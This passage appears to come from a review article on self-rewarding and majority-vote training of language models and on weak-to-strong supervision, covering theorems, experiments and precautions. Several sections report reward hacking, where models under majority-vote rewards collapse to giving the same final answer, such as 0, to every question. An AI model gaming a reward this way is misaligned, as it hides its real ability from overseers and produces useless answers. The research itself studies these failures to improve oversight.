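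Combining different checks usually helped. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, the best single check gave a gap of 2.5 points, while accepting only the answers that passed all three gave 3.7. Although the same model produced all the scores, those from different kinds of check were only weakly correlated, so one check often caught mistakes that another missed. This is a modest form of the benefit co-training gets from two views.

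### What newer measurements add

Davidson and colleagues studied how the gap on facts arises during training. They invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models forgot how to produce the original ones before they forgot how to recognise them. A gap therefore exists while a model has seen a fact often enough to recognise it but not often enough to recall it. The same pattern appeared in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash with stock prices and basketball scores.

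This is compatible with Song and colleagues' finding on trivia. Davidson and colleagues mainly tested whether a model can tell true statements from false ones when someone else supplies them. A self-rewarding model has to reject its own mistakes, which are probably the hardest for it to catch because they are the false answers it finds most plausible.

Changed facts are also a problem for self-scoring. After Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new answer, the models stopped giving the old one but still accepted both as correct. A self-rewarding model in that state would score both answers highly, so its scores would do little to distinguish the current fact from the outdated one.

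In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) compared a model's own judgments with correct ones. They used puzzles in which the solver has to work out which people are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. The training puzzles had two or three people and the test puzzles had up to eight. To reduce errors, the researchers had the model judge each of its answers several times and discarded the answers on which its verdicts were too divided.

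The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model solved 31.0% of the test puzzles before training and 40.7% after one round of training with its own judgments. Three rounds raised this to 44.1%, and training on easier puzzles before harder ones reached 44.8%. The model reached 53.3% when trained with correct judgments instead of its own. Stricter thresholds in the third round made the result worse, probably because they left fewer examples to learn from.

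Size again made a large difference. A 1-billion-parameter model improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%. A 12-billion-parameter model that could revise its answers after feedback from its own verifier reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with correct judgments. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, so today's best models may well have much larger gaps on such puzzles. But Qi and colleagues used a task with objective answers, so their results provide little evidence about judgments of honesty or harm.

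### Sharpening: moving probability to the best-rated answers

Huang and colleagues describe this kind of training as sharpening. It moves a model's probability onto the answers that the model itself rates most highly. Their theorems use the simplest possible rating, the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives to the whole answer:

r(y | x) = log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x. With this rating, the best answer is the one the model is most likely to write, which is often hard to find by ordinary sampling.

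How hard it is depends on the coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of

1 / (probability of the top-rated answer).

If that answer has a probability of 0.4, ten samples will include it more than 99% of the time, but if its probability is 0.01, even fifty samples will miss it about 60% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed for training grows at least in proportion to this coefficient, up to logarithmic factors. Sharpening by ordinary sampling therefore works only if the starting model gives its best answers enough probability.

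They analyse two families of algorithms. The first uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. For each prompt, it samples many answers and keeps the one with the highest rating. Let C be the coverage coefficient, ε the share of prompts on which the student may fail, and |Π| the number of possible models that training can choose from. The total number of samples is then on the order of

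C × log|Π| / ε²,

if it is enough for the student to put a fixed share of its probability, such as 60%, on the top-rated answer. This nearly matches the lower bound. A version that adjusts the number of samples to each prompt can reduce 1/ε² to 1/ε.

The second family uses reinforcement learning, with the rating as the reward and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A DPO-style version needs only two answers per prompt, but the best answer must be at least 1 + γ times as likely as any other, and the number of samples grows as 1/γ². If the top two answers have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, γ is 1/7 and 1/γ² is 49.

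Another version of reinforcement learning deliberately explores answers that the starting model would rarely write. It still needs the margin, but it can succeed even when the best answer has very little probability, if the class of possible models has a simple enough structure. For one such class, the work required grows polynomially with the number of features, while the work required to imitate the best of many samples can grow exponentially.

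Sharpening's effect on accuracy depends on whether likely answers are right, which has to be tested. Huang and colleagues sampled up to 50 answers from several models and kept the most likely one. For every model they tried, this was more accurate on at least one task than choosing the most likely token at each step. Correct answers also tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones. When they trained Phi-3.5-Mini on its own most likely answers, its accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 19% relative to its original token-by-token answers.

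The rating failed when a model had learned too little about a task for its probabilities to be informative. In other cases it failed because each extra token lowers an answer's probability, so the most likely answers were too short to include the reasoning the problem needed.

### A guarantee for many rounds

Huang and colleagues analyse sharpening towards the answers that one fixed starting model scores highest. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study a loop in which each new model supplies the next reward. The reward in round t is log πₜ(y | x), where πₜ is the current model. They call the average of 1 / (probability of the model's top answer) the policy condition number, κ. κ is the same quantity as the coverage coefficient, but it changes as the model does.

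A model that gives its top answer a probability of 0.4 on every prompt has a κ of 2.5. Long answers can make κ much larger. If the most likely answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003 and κ is about 38,000.

Their first theorem concerns a single round. A model fails on a prompt if it gives its own top answer a probability of at most one half. For some difficult problems, whatever algorithm the developer uses, the share of prompts on which it fails is at least on the order of

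√(κ₀ × log|Π| / n),

where κ₀ is the condition number of the starting model and n is the number of samples. A very uncertain model therefore can't reliably become confident in one round unless n is much larger than κ₀.

The second theorem covers T rounds with n samples in each. The share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of at most 1 − δ is at most on the order of

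(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)].

c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives to its top answer on any prompt, and γ is now the smallest difference in log-probability between the two leading answers. Only the second term in the brackets contains κ₀, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. If n is 10,000 and c is 0.04, that term shrinks by a factor of about 4.6 each round. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-reward overcomes a poor start, and that this explains why gains come early and then level off.

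The definition of c limits how much this fading can help. Since c covers every prompt and every round, including the starting model, κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c, so the term that fades is never larger than the term that stays. With c at 0.04, κ₀ is at most 25. The expression in brackets is then at most 10 after one round, 6.1 after two and 5.2 after three, and it never falls below 5. So the later rounds can at most halve the bound. A poor starting model also makes c small, which permanently raises the first term.

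### What the theorem proves

Neither theorem mentions whether the top answer is correct. To see why this matters, consider the update that the training would make with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Each round raises every answer's probability to a power and rescales the results to add up to 1:

πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ πₜ(y | x)^(1 + s).

The positive number s sets the strength of the update. (The letter s avoids confusion with the parameter β, which Fu and colleagues use in opposite ways in two versions of the objective.) The table follows one question with s = 1, so each round squares the probabilities. The model starts with a slight preference for a wrong answer.

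| Round | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, which is a success by Fu and colleagues' measure. The condition number falls from 2.5 to 1.4 in three rounds, and from the second round on, the model gives that answer a probability above one half. The theorem guarantees that the model becomes confident, but not that its answer is correct. Raising all the probabilities to the same positive power keeps them in the same order, so the wrong answer stays on top however long the loop runs.

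Such a loop can still raise average accuracy. Suppose that on 60 of 100 questions the model initially gives the right answer with probability 0.40 and the nearest rival with probability 0.35, and that on the other 40 these probabilities are swapped. The model starts out right 38% of the time. After three rounds it is right 54% of the time, and with more rounds accuracy approaches 60%. Sharpening makes the model consistently give the answer it already favored, which is right on 60 questions and wrong on the other 40. This would produce the early gains, plateau and loss of rare correct answers seen in the experiments.

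The result can be worse when a question has many good solutions, because the reward applies to the whole text of an answer. Suppose a model reaches the right result by ten different solutions, each with a probability of 0.05, and reaches a wrong result by a single solution with a probability of 0.10. The rest of its probability is spread thinly over hundreds of other answers. It starts out right half the time. With s = 1, this rises to 71% after one round, then falls to 38% and 4%, because the one wrong solution is likelier than any single right one. A developer who stopped measuring after the first round would think the method worked. (A majority vote, which adds together all solutions with the same result, would favour the right one here.)

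Real training departs from the exact update because it uses a limited number of samples and because what a network learns on one question affects its answers to others. The order of answers can therefore change, so practice on easy problems might help with harder ones. Song and colleagues mention this possibility, but the only extra gain they found came from better formatting. Fu and colleagues' theorem does not establish whether such changes would bring the model closer to the truth.

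### What a judging prompt could add

Yuan and colleagues' model didn't use its own log-probability as the reward. It read each finished answer with a separate prompt and gave it a score. If training uses that score instead, the exact update becomes

πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ πₜ(y | x) × exp(s × score).

This can change the order of the answers. Suppose that, for the same question, the wrong answers start at 0.40 and 0.25 and the right one at 0.35. The judge scores the right answer 0.7, the leading wrong answer 0.5 and the other wrong answer 0.3. With s = 1 and fixed scores, the right answer takes the lead after one round, with 0.41 against 0.39, and reaches 0.54 after three. If the judge's scores for the two leading answers were swapped, the right answer would instead fall to 0.29 after three rounds.

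The score can differ from the log-probability because the judging prompt gives the model a different task. Solving an equation requires finding a value, but the model can judge a solution by putting the value back into the equation. It can also check a finished sudoku row by row, or compare an essay's conclusion with the evidence. The model may be able to make these checks even if it didn't make them while writing the answer. Huang and colleagues note that their framework also allows a judge's score as the rating, in which case sharpening moves the model towards whatever the judge rates highest.

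A judging prompt also helps with alignment because it can penalise a model's existing bad habits. Suppose a model flatters the user in 60% of its answers. If the flattering answers also have the highest individual probabilities, a log-probability reward will make flattery more common, since it rewards whatever the model already tends to write. A judging prompt can include an instruction to mark flattery down. This works only if the model can recognise flattery in its own answers, and the same weights produce both the flattery and the verdict. The judge also changes with every round of training, as the meta-judge did.

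## The case against: a closed loop makes its early mistakes permanent

Sceptics of bootstrapping doubt that a model's judgments of its own answers reliably add information the answers lack. The cleanest test of their case removes the judge and trains a model on the majority vote among its own answers. No outside information enters the loop, and researchers who know the true answers can see which mistakes disappear and which become permanent.

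### Training on the majority

The best-known version is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025. The name reflects the fact that a model can train on the very questions in its test, because the method needs no answer key. Each step has four parts:

1. The model answers each question many times.
2. Its most common final answer becomes the pseudolabel.
3. Every answer that matches the pseudolabel earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0.
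4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the updated model votes in the next step.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised a mathematics model's majority-vote accuracy on 500 problems from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, the model's single answers were more accurate on average than its majority answers had been at the start, so it had done more than learn to repeat its old majority.

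Other models gain less. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran TTRL on the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B, which raised its average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems from 33% to 52%. Training on the same questions with their true answers raised it to 79%, though that is a generous upper bound because the model could partly memorise the answers. On the hardest set, the model's answers converged much faster under majority voting than with true answers, and accuracy levelled off soon after agreement reached its limit.

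### Why the leading answer takes over

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that majority-vote training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to one, whether or not that answer is true. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves a similar theorem by comparing the most likely answer with any rival. Each vote is more likely to go to that answer than to the rival, so it is more likely to beat the rival nine votes to five than to lose by the same count. The same is true of every uneven result, so the most likely answer wins the vote more often than the rival does.

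If training limits how far each model moves from the one before it, the average update is

πₖ₊₁(y) ∝ πₖ(y) × exp(vₖ(y) / β),

where πₖ(y) is the probability of answer y in round k, vₖ(y) is its chance of winning the vote, and β sets how strongly training resists change. The leader has the best chance of winning, so it gets the largest multiplier and pulls further ahead each round. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 55% of the time and the right one 45%, and takes 15 votes per round. With β = 1, the wrong answer's probability rises to 62%, 77%, 90% and 96% over four rounds. As with the power update for self-rewarding models, the truth plays no part.

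More votes don't help. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers questions with two possible answers and shows that the chance of a sampled majority differing from the model's own preference is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²),

where m is the number of votes and ρ is the probability of the right answer. In the example, 1,000 votes would reduce this chance to less than 1%, and the pseudolabel would almost always be wrong.

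Many training systems penalise distance from the original model instead of the previous one, which limits the damage. *SIMIT* (2026) shows that with a fixed penalty and a 0-or-1 reward, repeating the exact update changes nothing after the first round. With β = 1 and enough votes that the wrong answer always wins, the probability of the right answer in the example would fall from 45% to 23% and stay there.

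### Runs that rose and then collapsed

The theorem treats each question separately, and its worst case is a confident mistake on some of them. Longer experiments have found a failure that affects all questions at once.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers to problems from three collections, then tested it on other competition problems. With two of the collections, its peak accuracy matched that of the same model trained on true answers. With the third, DAPO, which contains 17,398 harder problems, accuracy again rose as fast as with true answers at first and roughly doubled, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. The model trained on true answers kept improving.

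The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. That behaviour earns the highest possible reward because the reward is based on how often the model's answers to a question match each other.

Zhang and colleagues warned in 2025 that a model could exploit majority voting by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found almost exactly this when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. Accuracy rose, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 the model was giving 0 as its final answer to every question, and it received full reward because all its answers agreed. In the paper's two printed examples, the model's reasoning reaches the correct result (68.4 grams of sugar in one case),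 but its final answer is still 0. The model could still do the chemistry, but the reward depended only on the final answer.

Collapse seems to be the usual result of long training. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026), by a team that includes developers of TTRL, tested a range of rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them, and when it fell depended more on the starting model than on the training settings. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that only a model with extra mathematical pretraining kept its gains under majority voting.

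Small sets of questions are an exception. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on a test of just 30 problems, it came to give the same answer each time it tried nearly any given problem, but its answers still differed from one problem to another and accuracy held up. They suggest that once all the answers to a question agree, they all earn the same reward, so training stops changing the model. In a large collection, there are always more questions on which the model's answers differ, and the model can easily make them agree by giving the same answer to every question.

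### A race decided by the first few votes

The convergence theorem describes the average update, but real training relies on small samples of votes. If two answers are nearly tied, a few chance votes can put the runner-up ahead, and training then reinforces its lead. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park et al., 2026) calculates how often this happens.

In the simplest case, each possible answer has its own adjustable score, and the probability that the runner-up eventually takes over is approximately

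P(runner-up wins) ≈ Φᶜ(g / (σ√η)).

Here g is the initial gap, defined as the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's probability to the runner-up's. The step size η measures how far one update moves the gap, and σ measures the accumulated noise in the votes. Φᶜ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution exceeds x. The approximation becomes exact as η shrinks, if g shrinks in proportion to √η.

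Early votes matter most because later training amplifies their effect. A lucky vote in the first few steps changes a small gap by a large proportion, but the same vote would barely change the gap once it has grown wide. In one of Hwang and colleagues' simulated examples, with eight votes per step, the initial runner-up wins 30% of the time. By the formula, either doubling the initial gap or dividing the step size by four would reduce that to about 15%. With very small steps, the initial leader nearly always wins, as the convergence theorem predicts.

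Noise can therefore save a right answer that starts slightly behind, or defeat one that starts slightly ahead. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the models in the experiments, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of 500 questions. So the sceptics' claim that early mistakes become permanent needs a small correction, because training locks in whichever answer wins the early rounds, and that may not be the answer the model preferred at the start. Noise is unlikely to overturn a wrong answer with a large lead, though. Under *SIMIT*'s idealised training, a wrong answer that starts with a probability of 80% has at least a 98.6% chance of staying on top through 100 rounds of 32 votes each.

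Hwang and colleagues tested their theory on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options each. They used 500 questions for each of three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, which answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. They counted a question as locked in once the model gave some letter a probability of 95%, and most runs trained a model on one question until that happened. They also trained models on groups of 2 to 64 questions. When they continued some of this group training for 300 steps, the models changed none of their 1,792 locked-in answers.

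### How other answers and other questions tilt the race

The simple formula predicted the outcomes badly. To fit the results, Hwang and colleagues would have needed to multiply its step size by between 12 and 40. The formula assumes that training can adjust each answer separately, but all of a neural network's answers depend on the same weights.

Suppose B and C are the leading options and D is far behind. Training pushes D down because D rarely wins a vote. If the network represents B and D in similar ways, the same change to the weights also lowers B, and C gains on B without winning any extra votes. Hwang and colleagues call this spillover. In one of their examples, two leading options start level and the votes favour neither, but spillover raises one of them three times as much as the other.

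They measured these connections before training and added their expected effect, B, to the gap:

P(runner-up wins) ≈ Φᶜ((g + B) / (σ√η)).

The noise term now also includes noise from spillover. A negative B favours the runner-up and can make it the likely winner even though it starts behind. The table compares the two formulas by their Brier scores, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25. The comparison covers runs where the outcome was uncertain and a check before training indicated that no third option would catch the leaders.

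| Model | Runs | Without spillover | With spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2,256 | 0.243 | 0.146 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,164 | 0.269 | 0.141 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 416 | 0.172 | 0.118 |

Without spillover, the forecasts for the two smaller models are about as good as a coin toss. Hwang and colleagues ran a fuller simulation before any training, and it also predicted the winners better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. The simulation's probabilities were too extreme for some models and not extreme enough for others.

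Questions also share the same weights, so an update that raises the probability of option C on one question can raise it on another. When models trained on one question at a time, the answer that led at the start won 83% of the time, but when they trained on groups of 64, it won only 68% of the time. Updates from questions that settle early keep pushing the model towards those questions' winning letters on undecided ones. This could be how a model starts to give the same answer to everything, although Hwang and colleagues did not study long written answers like those in the DAPO run.

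### The reply: wrong votes can cancel

Wilson and colleagues also start from the fact that questions share weights, but draw a more hopeful conclusion. Training adds up the changes from a batch of questions and applies them as a single update. In their measurements, less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a question came from that question's own contribution. A wrong pseudolabel therefore does little harm by itself, and the main concern is whether many wrong pseudolabels push the weights in the same direction.

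Suppose each question contributes one unit of useful change in a shared direction, plus five units of error. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their total grows only with the square root of the number of questions. A batch of 100 questions then produces 100 units of useful change and about 50 of error, while a batch of 10,000 produces 10,000 and about 500. But if all the errors point the same way, the total error is five times the useful change, however large the batch is. Blum and Mitchell's theorem on co-training relies on a similar distinction.

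Wilson and colleagues checked this by computing the updates that different rewards would produce from the same answers. They compared the updates by their cosine, which is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Across five models from the Qwen and Llama families, after correcting for the limited number of questions, they found that the cosine between the majority-vote update and the true-answer update was 1 within the margin of error. In the first training batch for their main model, 76 questions had a wrong majority, and the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

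They also took the true labels and flipped some of them, either at random or by a rule that penalised long correct answers and rewarded short incorrect ones. The table shows the estimated cosine with the true update. (Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.)

| Labels flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors by the overseer leave the direction of the training update intact, but a consistent bias with the same error rate can turn it away from the truth. An overseer that favours answers of a certain length on every task has such a bias, and larger batches will not remove it.

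The benefits also reached questions outside the training set. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 20 steps and tested it on 134 difficult problems. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. Training corrected 13 of these, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would explain, and made only 4% of the initially correct majority answers wrong. So training on some questions can correct answers to others, an effect that the theorem about a single question leaves out.

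But training on true answers still did better. On a broader set of 500 problems, the accuracy of single answers rose by 24 percentage points with majority votes and 26 with true answers. The accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority votes, but to 84.5% with true answers. Most of the gain from training on majority votes therefore came from single answers catching up with the majority, as the sceptics would expect.

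### When each result applies

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the experiments measured different things. Hwang and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same few questions and measured the results on those questions. Wilson and colleagues drew 256 questions per step from a pool of about 29,000 and tested the model on other problems. The lock-in law is therefore a better guide than cancellation when a model keeps returning to a small, fixed set of questions, and the reverse holds for large, varied batches early in training.

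Neither result fully explains the collapse on DAPO. Batch size may be one reason. In Wilson and colleagues' main model, the useful direction starts to dominate at roughly 40 to 50 questions per batch, but Shafayat and colleagues used only 16. Averaging over successive steps may make up for some of the difference.

Length of training is another likely reason. Wilson and colleagues' run covered 5,120 questions, while Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after 6,400 to 9,600. The models and settings differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the shorter run could easily have ended before a collapse. That run did show some warning signs. The share of answers in a readable format fell from 84% to 75% between steps 8 and 20, and the randomness of the model's output rose sharply after step 15.

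Errors can also accumulate across steps even if they nearly cancel within each batch. Wilson and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.03 between the errors at nine successive steps, versus 0.40 for the useful part of the updates. Though the errors were only weakly aligned, their total still grew slightly faster than it would have if their directions had been random. Over hundreds of steps, a small shared component could become important.

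Cancellation also depends on the kind of question. Wilson and colleagues expect it to fail on widely shared misconceptions, where the same false belief produces wrong votes on many questions. An overseer with a blind spot for a whole type of task is in a similar position, though applying the result to oversight is an inference. Related examples would reinforce the mistake instead of correcting it, as in the isolated cluster of thermal images.

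### Catching a wrong majority before it hardens

Developers can take some precautions before training begins. Hwang and colleagues' forecasts identify questions whose outcome is still open, so a developer with a limited budget for true labels could spend it on those questions. However, the forecasts don't show which answer is right, and a question may look settled because a wrong answer is firmly established. To assess a model as a whole, He and colleagues propose measuring how many steps of such training it can take before it collapses, as a quick indication of how much it would gain from reinforcement learning with true rewards.

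The starting model can also be improved. Majority-vote training failed on Llama-3.2-3B until Rahman and colleagues trained the model on worked solutions that included the reasoning. Extra pretraining on mathematical text increased the gains but was not enough on its own.

Shafayat and colleagues delayed the collapse by training only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems. They could identify these without an answer key by choosing the problems on which the model's answers agreed most. The model then kept improving through three passes over the data. Because this method avoids the hard questions, it does little for a developer who needs a model to learn them.

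They also took all the pseudolabels from the original model and never updated them. Training reached about the same accuracy and became more stable, because the model could no longer raise its reward by changing the vote. But in a similar test, Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model, though nearly as accurate as votes from the current one, produced far less of the change that true answers would have produced.

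During training, the aim is to intervene while the right answer still gets some votes. According to Hwang and colleagues, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the right answer survives as a minority during an early window, after which a wrong majority is almost impossible to reverse. Lin and colleagues detect this window from how often answers flip. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang and colleagues give less weight to questions on which the model produces very few distinct answers. Together with weighting votes by confidence, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 52% to about 54%, far below the 79% it reached with true answers.

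Collapse is harder to reverse than to prevent. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) gradually changed how strongly training encouraged a model to try different answers, and found that a collapsed model needed stronger encouragement to recover than it would have needed to avoid collapsing. In one collapsed state, the model's most likely answer to every question was the same letter, and its accuracy was 12%.

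The vote can also be a poor summary of the model's answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that majority voting gives biased rewards when the samples are correlated, and estimates the reward from the whole distribution of answers instead. This keeps information about minority answers, but all the information still comes from the same model.

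An outside check can reject an answer even when every sample agrees on it. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the vote only proposes an answer, and a proof must confirm it before it earns a reward. Rewarding the majority answer when verification failed worked worse than plain majority voting. Giving no reward in those cases avoided reinforcing errors but slowed learning. Even a small labelled set helps. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems with their answers and used them to stop training near peak performance. This limits the damage but doesn't correct the wrong majorities that remain.

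### What would settle the dispute

In long training on large batches, the sceptics expect errors on different questions to begin to align, wrong answers to become permanent, and accuracy to eventually fall, even with fresh questions in every batch. If cancellation continues to work, the errors should instead stay unrelated for thousands of steps, and the accuracy of the majority answer should keep rising.

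A decisive experiment would train the same model several times from the same starting point, on majority votes and on true answers, with batches of 16 and of several hundred questions. Training would continue well past the point at which Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed. Throughout, the researchers would measure how closely the errors align. They would also track two groups of questions on which the majority answer was wrong at the start, one that the model trains on repeatedly and one that it never sees in training. Some questions should share a common misconception and others should have unrelated mistakes, because the theory of cancellation predicts that only those with unrelated mistakes will improve.

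The experiment would also need larger models and long written answers, which Hwang and colleagues leave open. If the errors start to align before accuracy falls, that could serve as an early warning. But measuring alignment requires true answers for at least a sample of the questions, so a developer could not get that warning from inside a closed loop.

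## Whether the student copies the overseer's mistakes

A model that trains on its own majority answers starts out with all of its overseer's mistakes, because student and overseer are the same model. When the labels come from another model or from a person, the student may already be able to answer correctly some of the questions the overseer gets wrong. Optimists hope that the student can't easily reproduce the overseer's mistakes. Sceptics expect the student to share many of those mistakes from the start and to learn others in training.

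### A small model teaches a large one

The best-known test is OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). It used small language models as stand-ins for people, and large ones as stand-ins for future models whose work people can't judge reliably. Burns and colleagues trained a small model, the overseer, on true labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Their score, the performance gap recovered, is the student's improvement over its overseer as a fraction of the improvement the same large model makes when trained on true labels.

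On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. With the smallest overseer, it recovered about 25%. Burns and colleagues raised that to nearly 80% by adding a confidence loss, a training term that strengthens the student's own confident predictions even when they contradict the label.

Students did less well on other tasks. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest overseers recovered almost none of the gap, though recovery could exceed 40% when overseer and student were close in size. Results were weakest in reward modelling, where the student learns to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. First training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the preferences, raised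 recovery by 10 to 20 percentage points. Reward modelling is the closest of these tasks to real alignment training, and Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback may work poorly for superhuman models without better methods. Anthropic's Claude agents later did far better in one experiment, but the gain did not carry over to production training.

The students copied some of the overseer's mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with the overseer more often than it was right, which can only happen if they share some of its errors. Suppose an overseer is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and the student repeats 95% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The two then agree on 84.5% of the questions, and the student is right on 78.5%.

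Larger students copied fewer of the overseer's mistakes, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least when they train briefly on limited data. But when the student was much larger than the overseer, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once. It was probably learning the pattern of the overseer's mistakes, since it hadn't yet seen any example repeatedly and so couldn't have been memorising repeated ones. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap, but finding that moment requires true labels.

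Human overseers may be easier to imitate than small classifiers. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which includes many human mistakes but few examples of a small classifier's errors. Burns and colleagues warn that a future model might therefore learn to predict what a person would say instead of giving its own best answer. They also note that the pretraining data probably contained questions similar to those in the tests, which would have made the students' knowledge unusually easy to bring out.

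### Why a mistake can be hard to fit

Lang and colleagues explain how a student can fail to copy a mistake it was trained to copy. Their example is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives it no label. The rule would mislabel a review that calls a film "an incredible waste of time".

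A student that only counts words can learn this rule exactly, including its mistakes. A student that works from a numerical summary of each review's meaning can't do so as easily. A review and its paraphrase have similar summaries, so copying a mistake on one review tends to cause errors on similar reviews that were labelled correctly. If this student calls the misjudged review positive, it will probably also call "a horrible waste of time" positive, which is correctly labelled negative.

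Lang and colleagues call this effect pseudolabel correction. It relies on neighbours much as Wei and colleagues' theorem on clustered data does. In a second effect, coverage expansion, the student also does well on examples the overseer left unlabelled. For example, a review that contains neither word still has paraphrases that contain one of them, and a student that treats paraphrases alike will give it their labels.

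Wei and colleagues require every set of examples up to a certain size to expand. Lang and colleagues require this only of sets that some possible student could get right or wrong as a group. For example, 50 reviews scattered through the collection might have few neighbours outside the group. They would break Wei and colleagues' condition, but they do no harm if no student of the chosen kind can separate them from the rest. Lang and colleagues' condition is also easier to test, because researchers can use a sample to reliably estimate expansion for the sets a simple class of students can produce, but not for every conceivable set. A more flexible class can produce more sets, so the condition becomes harder to meet.

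The guarantee itself takes only a little arithmetic. Within one class, let e be the overseer's error rate, D the share of labelled examples on which the student disagrees with the overseer, and h the share of the overseer's mistakes that the student corrects. With two possible labels, each disagreement either corrects a mistake or spoils a correct label, so the student's error rate is

e′ = D + e(1 − 2h).

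The student improves on the overseer if more than half of its disagreements with the overseer are corrections. Expansion puts a lower limit on h, the share of the overseer's mistakes that the student corrects. Let g be the share of the overseer's correct labels that the student keeps. If the examples with those labels have neighbours among at least a share c × g of the mislabelled examples, a student that gives neighbours the same label must get those neighbours right too. So h is at least c × g.

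Lang and colleagues measured c for the film reviews, using a language model to write the paraphrases. The table shows the results for reviews that the rule labelled. The student's error rates are the worst of five training runs.

| True class | Overseer's error | Expansion c | Student's disagreement | Upper limit on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.11 | 0.848 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
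| Positive | 0.33 | 0.497 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

For negative reviews, these figures mean that a consistent student must keep at least 97% of the correct labels and fix at least 82% of the mistakes. For positive reviews, they guarantee only that it fixes at least 37% of the mistakes, so the upper limit on its error rate is higher than the overseer's own error rate. The student was more accurate than the overseer on negative reviews and slightly less accurate on positive ones. On reviews that the rule had left unlabelled, its error rates were 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, far better than guessing.

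This is one test with one simple rule. The limit also depends on D, which is known only after training. Measuring c required true labels. Lang and colleagues searched for the worst-expanding set by retraining the student on different samples, a shortcut that could miss a set that expands even worse.

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, build on this theory to ask which training examples help. Suppose an overseer can recognise fraudulent emails only by misspelled bank names, while the student could also learn to recognise forged routing data. The overseer labels emails with both signs reliably, so the student can learn from them what forged routing data looks like and then catch fraudulent emails that have no misspelling. Emails with only forged routing data get unreliable labels and teach the student little. The student's improvement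 therefore depends on how many emails have both signs.

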